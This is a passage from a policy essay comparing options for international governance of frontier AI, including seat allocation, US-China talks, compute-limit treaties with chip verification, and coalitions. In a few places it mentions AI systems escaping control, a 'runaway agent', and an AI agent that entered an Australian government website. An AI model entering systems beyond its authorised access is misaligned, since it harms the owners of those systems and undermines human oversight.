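|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Tests frontier models but owns none | High: a wealthy, heavily digital economy | 0.8% of the world's people; permanent seat |
| France | One independent developer, behind the frontier | High, for the same reasons | 0.8%; permanent seat |
| Russia | Runs other countries' open-weight models | High, though sanctions have reduced its use of American systems | 1.8%; permanent seat |
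| India | No frontier model, but many engineers and users | Very high: dense cities and nationwide digital payments | 18%; no permanent seat |
| Kenya | No frontier model and very little compute | High: much daily business depends on mobile money | 0.7%; no permanent seat for any African state |

None of the five would qualify for a veto as a builder of frontier AI. Britain and France come closest, but their claims to permanent seats are weak on representation because they have small populations and Europe already has plenty of votes. Russia's best claim is that it could undermine a rule on AI misuse. That is a reason to negotiate with Russia, but granting a seat on that ground would reward any state that threatened to cause trouble.

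India is the clearest example of how the criterion for allocating permanent seats affects who would get one. It has more people than any other country but no permanent seat, and on representation its claim is better than those of Britain, France and Russia combined. It would not get a seat on AI capability. In 2024 its government approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, roughly 1% of what private investors put into American AI that year.

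Kenya's population is small, but it belongs to a region with 54 of the UN's 193 members. Kenyan contract workers also labelled violent and abusive text that OpenAI used to build a safety filter, a contribution to the technology that compute rankings don't count. An African seat would address the complaint about representation but would not give the Council any control over a training run in Tennessee.

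### The nuclear comparison

The five permanent members are also the five officially recognised nuclear powers, but they all received their seats before they had tested a nuclear weapon. The dates therefore do not support using the Council as a precedent for matching seats to the decisive technology. Governments signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb three weeks later. The Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, Britain on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964.

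Even then the match was incomplete, because the government in Beijing had carried out the Chinese test while the government in Taiwan held China's seat until 25 October 1971. India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, so the permanent members were the only five states to have tested for just over two and a half years. If Israel had already built a bomb by 1971, as most specialists believe, they were never the only five states to have one. Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

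None of these later nuclear states gained a permanent seat. The Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and put sanctions on North Korea within a week of its first test. It has dealt with nuclear dangers for half a century while four nuclear-armed states had no veto. It has sometimes failed, most obviously with North Korea, but giving North Korea a permanent seat would hardly have helped.

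The idea that the permanent members match the nuclear-weapon states survives largely because of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and these are the five permanent members. In 1969 Pakistan proposed applying the same match to the IAEA's Board, arguing that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. Mayhew found little support for the idea among the other governments, even though the Board dealt entirely with nuclear technology.

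AI would fit fixed seats even less well. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay against creating a single global AI agency, Nabil points out that a handful of states dominate the nuclear sector, while technology firms, start-ups and universities have driven most recent American progress in AI. He also argues that nuclear technology depends on reactors, fissile material and knowledge that is often secret, whereas the main inputs to AI are digital and easier to get.

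Nabil's account of the inputs describes using AI better than it describes building frontier models. Training a frontier model now takes tens of thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which are physical inputs, as a reactor is. But the finished model is a file, and someone who copied its weights would need only enough chips to run it, whereas a thief with a bomb design would still need plutonium. A single leak could therefore give a frontier model to a state that had never built one.

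Nuclear status also changes more slowly than AI capability. Every state that tested a bomb between 1945 and 1964 still has nuclear weapons, except the Soviet Union, whose successor, Russia, has them. The order of the leading AI models can change several times in a year, and the lead in known compute has changed hands since 2021, so a fixed list of seats based on AI capability could soon be out of date.

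### How three bodies reserve seats for capable states

The IAEA comes closest to allocating seats by capability. Under Article VI of its Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes the production of source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium. The Board then adds the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. There are currently 13 designated members, who serve for one year. The General Conference, to which all members belong, elects 22 more for two years, mostly by regional quota, and these members cannot stand for immediate re-election. The Board decides by majority, or by two-thirds on the budget, and no member has a veto.

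The rules allow the Board to drop a state that has fallen behind when it reviews the seats each year, but it has mostly added seats. In 1957 the "most advanced" group had five members, which were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Canada qualified even though it had no nuclear weapons. The group later grew to nine and then to ten, when the People's Republic of China joined the agency in 1984. According to Mayhew, the Board recommended the Chinese seat unanimously and without discussion, when members had been arguing for seven years about extra seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

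The designated members' hold on their seats has drawn complaints for decades. In 1969 the United States acknowledged that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". Since 2015 Iran has called the membership of the advanced states "self-perpetuating" and "quasi-permanent". In one exception, the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt in 1977 in place of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid.

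The agency has also never settled how to measure "most advanced". In 1982 Spain proposed using each state's capacity to generate nuclear power, which could be verified, but the wider reform that included this proposal never passed. A working group in 1988 tried six formulas for sharing out seats, including population, research ability and financial contributions, and concluded that it was futile to rely on any single factor. In the 1990s an expert group came close to agreeing on a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. A formula for AI would run into the same dispute over weights, because Britain does badly on compute and well on testing.

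The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, lets its member states decide by vote which of them qualify for a seat on its Council. Every three years, its Assembly of 193 states elects the 36 Council members in three rounds. Under ICAO's published election rules, the first round is for "States of chief importance in air transport", the second is for states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and the third ensures that every major region has members. To win, a state needs a majority of the states voting in a secret ballot, but the rules set no minimum amount of air traffic.

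A state can therefore lose its seat for reasons unrelated to its importance to aviation. Russia lost its seat in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. FlightGlobal reports that it received 80 votes when it needed 86, while the ten successful candidates in that round each got at least 147. It tried again in September 2025 and won 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). Some of the shortest routes between Europe and East Asia still cross Russian airspace. ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028* lists Britain and France in the top category and India in the second, while Russia and Kenya are absent.

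Electing states to seats lets members punish a state for its conduct, which assigning seats by capability does not. ICAO can manage without Russia on its Council, but an AI body that voted out the United States after a serious accident would lose the government with the most power to prevent another one.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets states gain decision-making rights through scientific research. Its twelve original signatories hold these rights, known as consultative status, permanently. Under Article IX, a state that joins later has them only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 29 states with this status among the treaty's 58 parties. Since 1998 an applicant must also have accepted the treaty's environmental protocol,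 and every state that already has the status must agree to admit it.

This last requirement lets any state already in the group veto a newcomer. At a meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied and failed. Russia questioned whether Canada did enough research, given that it has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. Belarus faced doubts about its science, but its support for Russia's war against Ukraine had also made its admission difficult, since Ukraine must agree. Ferrada describes how formally separate applications had become linked, so opposition to one made opposition to another more likely. The original twelve states face no test of their research, even if they stop doing it.

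### What an IAEA-style rule would give for AI

Suppose a new AI body copied the IAEA's rule, with advanced chips in place of uranium. The United States and China would certainly be among the ten most advanced members. The chip clause would probably bring in Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan would be left out only because it could not join as a state. Britain could qualify through its researchers and its testing institute, and France through Mistral. Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would all have a case for the last three places.

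Small differences in that ranking could have odd effects. The IAEA puts the Middle East and South Asia in one region. If the United Arab Emirates ranked tenth because of its data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, that region would already have a member among the ten, and India would lose its chance of a regional seat. Russia might get one as the most advanced state in Eastern Europe. Kenya would have to compete with Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa for the African seat, or stand for election.

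If Canada and Germany took the other two places, the ten would include no member from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, or South East Asia and the Pacific. Adding one from each of these four regions would make 14 designated members. With 22 elected members, as at the IAEA, the body would have 36 in all. A majority would be 19 votes, so the elected members could outvote the United States and China together. This body would be fairer than one made up only of builders, but it would not guarantee the builders' consent, which was the original reason for linking seats to capability.

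A capability rule could also encourage the race it was meant to control. Antarctica offers some evidence that states will invest to qualify for a seat. China opened its first station there in February 1985 and gained consultative status that October. South Korea opened one in February 1988 and gained the status in October 1989. Both built on King George Island, one of the easiest parts of Antarctica to reach. Both also had scientific reasons to go. The same incentive would be more harmful in AI, because each new frontier developer would add to the risk that the AI body existed to reduce, while an extra research station does little harm.

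This effect would probably be small for the United States and China, which are competing for much larger gains and would have secure seats anyway. It would matter more for governments near the cut-off that were already considering a national model or a large public cluster. Since only ten could qualify, each would have a reason to keep up with the others.

The rule would also give the leaders official approval. In the 1956 negotiations, Denmark warned that reserved seats for nuclear producers could divide nations "into groups of unequal status". India feared that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". India later refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and built its own bomb. A list of recognised AI powers could provoke the same resentment in the states most able to become AI powers next.

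ICAO's second category suggests a better way to use capability, because it rewards states for providing facilities that everyone needs. An AI body could reserve some seats for states that test models for others, investigate incidents or train foreign inspectors. Britain already does some of this work well and would qualify. It launched the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, which India and several other middle powers could also afford. Kenya would probably need partners, perhaps in a shared African institute.

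## Would the United States and China alone, or a small group of capable states, work better?

A small group can avoid having to agree on how to measure capability, because its founders choose one another. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier training, but two states are too few for many other purposes, such as warning the victims of an incident or preventing the misuse of open-weight models. The two governments began talking about AI risk in 2026, but by early December it was unclear whether their new warning channel was in use.

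### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Biden administration had held one such meeting with China, in Geneva in May 2024, but no second meeting followed. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The discussion did not cover export controls on chips. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of the two countries' trade consultations, which Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead.

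Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Their accounts differ mainly in wording. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry called them the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that China expected the next exchange in November, while the White House promised one by November.

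The two countries disagree more seriously about how much the dialogue should do. When Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked on 28 September whether it would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Washington rejects global governance of AI, so it may consider a two-power channel sufficient.

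There is no good public evidence that the November exchange took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade channel. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. They could still have held the session on the 27th, but neither government is reported to have announced any results from one.

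Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese readout called more generally for keeping the technology under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in November 2024, that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers more, but it is hard to know what would count as breaking it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

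The incident channel has the same weakness. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion by a runaway agent and an AI-driven market crash would involve different officials. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said in Hong Kong that the two sides should align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report.

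### Why two might manage what fifteen cannot

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made the best-known case for starting with the United States and China in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. They argued that the two governments should begin talks while only a few developers could build the most advanced systems, and that wider arrangements would have to follow. A two-state arrangement can act only when both states agree.

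Part of the advantage of a smaller group is that it has fewer pairs of states that might bring a quarrel into the negotiation. A group of *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two states make one pair, five make ten and fifteen make 105. An agreement between only the United States and China also avoids the French, British and Russian vetoes, which stopped about 37% of otherwise acceptable texts in the earlier invented example.

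The advantage of having only two parties depends on their controlling most of the hardware. On Epoch AI's count for May 2025, the United States and China together had 88.6% of known AI cluster performance. Each could therefore address most of the danger by monitoring only the other, and could respond to cheating by resuming its own training. They could also discuss a weakness in a power grid's software without describing it to the Security Council's thirteen other members.

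Even talks that produce no agreement might be useful. Former American officials argued in July that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but also to say little.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by a security policy centre in Geneva, finds the major powers converging on four dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. It recommends narrow steps such as testing before release and reporting incidents within about 72 hours. These steps are reasonable for a first agreement. But agreeing on the dangers doesn't settle who would inspect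 each country's laboratories, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The states left out of a two-power deal

The most serious objection to a channel between only the United States and China is that other countries would bear risks they had no chance to discuss. Such a channel would apparently not have helped Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, because the incident did not involve China. The two powers might also make agreements that harm other countries. For example, they could agree to keep their strongest models closed, which would reduce misuse but also deprive countries that depend on open-weight releases of near-frontier AI.

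A defender of an agreement between only the United States and China can reply that Australia is safer if those two countries restrain themselves, even if it had no part in the talks. Each could also promise to warn any third country harmed by its companies' systems, and would give up very little by doing so. That promise would address the need for warnings, but not the concern about bargains the two countries make without the others.

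The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting multilateral rules on military AI and a role for the UN. The Egyptian news site El-Balad, relaying the South China Morning Post, quotes an economist in Beijing as saying that European countries did not want to be left out of these discussions. The Netherlands has a direct interest because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML.

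States outside the deal could also catch up. Suppose that the United States and China froze their compute while everyone else's grew at 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate. The outsiders would start with 11.4% of the known total and would need 7.8 times as much to match the other two:

ln 7.8 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.7 years

In practice they would take much longer, because Washington can refuse licences for the chips. American law also applies to many American-owned machines in other countries. A two-power limit would therefore depend partly on American export controls, which China sees as a weapon against it.

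The other main weakness is that a two-country arrangement depends on the rest of the relationship. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. The wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trade officials also run the AI talks, so a tariff dispute could interrupt both trade and AI negotiations.

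China has cut contacts with the United States before. It cancelled several military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries already had a defence telephone link.

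The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a more hopeful case. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, although they were bitter rivals and supported opposite sides. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments, which helped. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 have alarmed people in Washington and Beijing, but not on that scale.

### Agreements led by the two and open to others

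A two-power agreement could let other states join later. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI, a research organisation in California, believes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods.

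Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would be encouraged to join. A technical body would run the inspections and keep the limits up to date. Whatever the coalition's formal voting rules, the United States and China would each have a veto in practice, because the limits would not survive if either left.

The draft's main rule limits the total number of operations used to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the upper limit. Developers could keep running existing models but could not train new ones at close to the present scale. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits impossible to check, such as research into training strong models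 with far less hardware.

Verification starts with the chips. Members would track them from the factory, find those already sold, and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The figure of 16 sounds absurdly low until one works out how long such a cluster would need. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. To reach the upper limit, 16 chips would take:

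10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about seven hours. Small unregistered clusters could break the rule only very slowly, unless better algorithms let them do more with each operation. Checking the research ban would be harder, because a few people with a good idea could work without a large facility. The draft relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblower protection to detect such research.

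The obvious objection is that neither leader wants such an agreement. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said in Hong Kong that development was "paramount", though he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. MIRI's team concedes that the political will does not exist, but argues that governments may want a worked-out text at short notice after a disaster or a frightening advance, when it would be too late to draft one. That is a good reason to have written the text, but it doesn't make its limits any more acceptable now. GCSP finds governments converging on compute levels of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, which are at least a hundred times higher than those limits and would only trigger closer scrutiny.

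The 1963 test ban treaty is a precedent for a small group agreeing terms before inviting others to join, though not for the severity of the terms. After larger negotiations had been failing for years, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow that July to agree a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They opened the treaty to all states, and more than a hundred signed within months. The three kept control of the text because any amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three of them.

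The test ban also shows that such a treaty can't stop states that refuse to join. France and China didn't sign because they were still developing their weapons, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also restricted its founders much less than the MIRI draft would, because they could go on testing underground. An AI agreement that let both leaders continue development in some other way would be easier to sign but would reduce the risk less.

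### Building the most dangerous systems together

A joint laboratory would end the AI race by leaving no competitors. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid such work everywhere else, jointly support the laboratory and share the benefits, while companies could still make narrower systems. The idea has roots in the American plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have owned the most dangerous nuclear facilities.

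Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept the ban and what rules would enforce it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan by Miotti and three others, placed a joint laboratory inside a system of treaties and had an international commission set the limits. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar looked for a workable way to share control.

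Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in 1964, with votes based on investment. The American member held 61% of the votes, enough to block decisions, but it needed partners with another 12.5% to pass them. Under a permanent agreement in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board. This arrangement got the project going quickly under American leadership while promising the partners more influence later. A similar arrangement for AI might suit Washington better than a body with equal votes.

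The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did no harm, but two competing joint AI laboratories would recreate the race with better-funded teams.

The main difficulty for any consortium is therefore whether to include China. If China is a member, its scientists learn the best American methods, and the American lead of roughly six to eight months disappears. Bessent considers that lead the best defence against what he called "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China is not a member, it has no reason to stop its own work. Supporters can answer that a lead of a few months is hardly worth protecting if both sides are racing towards systems that neither can control. That argument will persuade only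 those who accept that the danger is real and near, which the American government has not done.

A single laboratory would also concentrate great power and risk, since a thief or a rogue director would need to compromise only one institution, but it would be easier to guard than several competing companies. There are no public reports of any government starting such a project. The European Union has compared its planned "AI gigafactories" with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but these are shared computing centres that would increase the number of places able to train large models.

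### Allies and large economies

An alliance of friendly states is easier to assemble. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the AI race, replied that nobody could control the systems such a coalition would be hurrying to build. Amodei's plan accounts for rivals who refuse every agreement, but it works only if the coalition can stay ahead without giving up on safety.

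The United States has since taken a narrower approach. In November 2026 it and nine partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the AI supply chain. They want to keep goods, software and know-how from adversaries who could use them to gain a military or intelligence advantage, and they plan joint working groups, including one on AI security. The declaration apparently doesn't limit what the members themselves may build. China objected to closed "small circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026).

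| Group | States | Frontier states | Permanent members | Main chip-supply states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 | United States | Britain, France, United States | Japan |
| San Francisco declaration | 10 | United States | Britain, United States | Japan, South Korea |
| G20 | 19 | United States, China | All five | Japan, South Korea |

The G7 is an annual meeting of seven rich democracies, with the European Union also taking part. It works by consensus and has no treaty or permanent staff. In 2023, under Japanese leadership, it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, covering testing, security and incident reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has since collected public reports from companies on how they follow the code. The first 20 organisations to file one included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.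 The G7 is a sensible venue for setting common standards among American companies, but it cannot be used to negotiate with China, which is not a member.

The G20 includes both frontier states, the United States and China, along with 17 other countries, the EU and the African Union. No other small forum regularly brings the American and Chinese leaders together with those of India, Brazil and Japan. Trump and Xi are expected at the G20's Miami summit in December 2026. Britain will hold the presidency in 2027, which will let it set the agenda and invite guests. It could invite the Netherlands, but a Taiwanese invitation is very unlikely.

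Consensus is the obstacle here, since it gives all 21 members a veto. Apply the same invented figures as before, with Russia accepting a text 70% of the time and each of the 18 others besides the United States and China accepting it 95% of the time:

0.95¹⁸ × 0.70 ≈ 0.28

A demanding text would thus do worse in the G20 than in the Council, where the comparable figure was 0.63. The G20 avoids deadlock by making non-binding agreements, such as its 2019 AI principles. Membership also doesn't guarantee an invitation to its summits. In November 2025, Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, the only African country with its own membership, to the summit hosted by the United States. Britain's best chance may be to persuade both frontier states to accept shared definitions and testing methods, which neither would see as giving in.

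### How small bodies spread their rules

Small groups of states have sometimes started quickly and later set rules for most of the world. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, cites the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as proof that governments can move fast when they focus on what a new body has to do. The two worked differently, and only one depended on outsiders changing their behaviour.

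Sixteen oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in November 1974, about a year after Arab exporters imposed an embargo. Members agreed to hold emergency stocks, later fixed at 90 days of net imports, and to share oil in a severe shortage. Votes partly reflected how much oil each country used. France did not join until 1992, but its absence did not prevent the others from acting. The agency now has more than 30 members, but they must belong to the OECD, so China and India are only associates.

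The International Energy Agency didn't need the oil exporters' consent, because its purpose was to reduce the damage from an embargo. An AI equivalent would be a group of exposed states that pooled testing staff, shared warnings and helped one another restore damaged systems. Australia, Britain, Japan and Kenya could start one without American or Chinese consent. It would reduce the harm from a frontier model, but it could not stop the next training run.

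The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tries to change what other countries do. The G7 created it, with 16 members, at its Paris summit in July 1989 to combat money laundering. By April 1990 it had published 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers. Experts from other members review each country's laws and practice, and the group decides by consensus.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) made outsiders comply by publicly naming those that didn't. In June 2000 it listed 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, and banks began to treat business with them as risky. The list eventually included 23, all of which had made enough progress to be removed by October 2006. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being placed on FATF's later "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6%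 of GDP. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to FATF's recommendations. The Security Council urged all states to follow them in resolution 1617 of 2005, although most UN members had no part in writing them.

The method works when the group controls something that outsiders need, in this case access to the big financial centres. A group that included the United States could use advanced chips in the same way. It might refuse to supply any data centre whose operator failed a security inspection, and a country such as the United Arab Emirates would have strong reasons to comply. China would suffer too, but it already faces such restrictions and has responded by building its own chips, so a further threat would put less pressure on it.

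### When the strongest state breaks the rules

FATF's experience with the United States is the best test of whether this kind of pressure can influence the country with the most frontier AI. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on one recommendation, because the authorities often could not find out who really owned an American company. The United States was not put on the grey list, though a small country with several ratings like that might have been.

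In January 2021, more than four years after the review, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the country's rating in 2024. The reviewers had given American reformers a useful argument, which helped get the law passed. But no bank was going to treat the United States as too risky for business, and in March 2025, after a change of administration, the Treasury undid most of the result by exempting all domestic companies from the requirement.

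Russia's case supports the same conclusion. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not grant Ukraine's request to blacklist the country. Listing a country requires consensus, and several large members have close economic ties with Moscow.

One improvement would be to adopt the "consensus minus one" rule that the *IPS Journal* article recommends. The OECD's group against bribery uses this rule to approve its assessments, so the country under review cannot prevent publication. In a body of twenty states, the rule would let the others publish a critical report on American laboratories, but if the United States and China were the only members, each would be judged only by its rival, which neither would accept.

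The same article gives another reason to expect a slower start for AI. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because it brings together officials with similar jobs, and FATF and the IEA could likewise draw mostly on finance and energy ministries, respectively. For AI, by contrast, Britain would naturally send its AI Security Institute, while the United States has put its treasury secretary in charge of the talks with China. Few of their counterparts in other countries could give orders to an AI developer.

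A G7 body could start with American companies, agree on tests and incident definitions, and leave membership open to China. China joined the Financial Action Task Force this way in 2007, eighteen years after the G7 founded it.

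## Would a wider coalition or a body open to all states work better?

A wider coalition could probably get frontier developers to accept outside testing and report incidents, because it includes markets where they want to sell. It could not make the United States or China stop a training run. Bodies open to every state are even weaker at enforcement, but no permanent member can veto their creation. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI even though the United States voted against it. Such a panel could supply the Security Council with evidence but could not replace it.

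### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, two days before the Council's meeting on frontier AI. In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
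2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability that triggers a response, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Inspectors can check a compute threshold during training by counting chips and hours. Checking a capability threshold requires testing the model, which only the developer can allow before release. Unless companies give evaluators access, the new institution wouldn't know when to convene.

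The word "explore" commits nobody to anything. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

DCNews, a Romanian site relaying Politico, reports that Stubb and Støre would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN. Stubb wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label, which DCNews takes as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre also compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But he hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject too, because they are more focused than the UN.

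The Finnish government's page lists 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission.

| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, European Commission |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
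| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

No permanent member of the Council is on this list of signatories, although it remained open to new ones. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, so her signature does not commit France. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that the countries that had not signed might not object in principle and might prefer to launch their own text. Britain was already planning to work through the G20.

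The list is less representative than its geographical spread suggests. Its 20 countries have about 6% of the world's people, or 9% with the rest of the European Union, while the United States and China together have 21%. No country in Latin America or South Asia signed. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia were the only signatories on the Council in 2026, which gave the group three of the nine votes needed even for a procedural decision.

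### What followed

Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day and repeated its request for an institution. Seven weeks later France launched its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Finnish–Norwegian call and the September Council meeting as groundwork. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November. France was the only permanent member among them and the only signatory that had not been on the earlier list.

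The main difference is that companies signed too. *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, names ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. France attracted fewer states than Finland and Norway had, but it got promises from two of the leading American developers, who can turn a model off.

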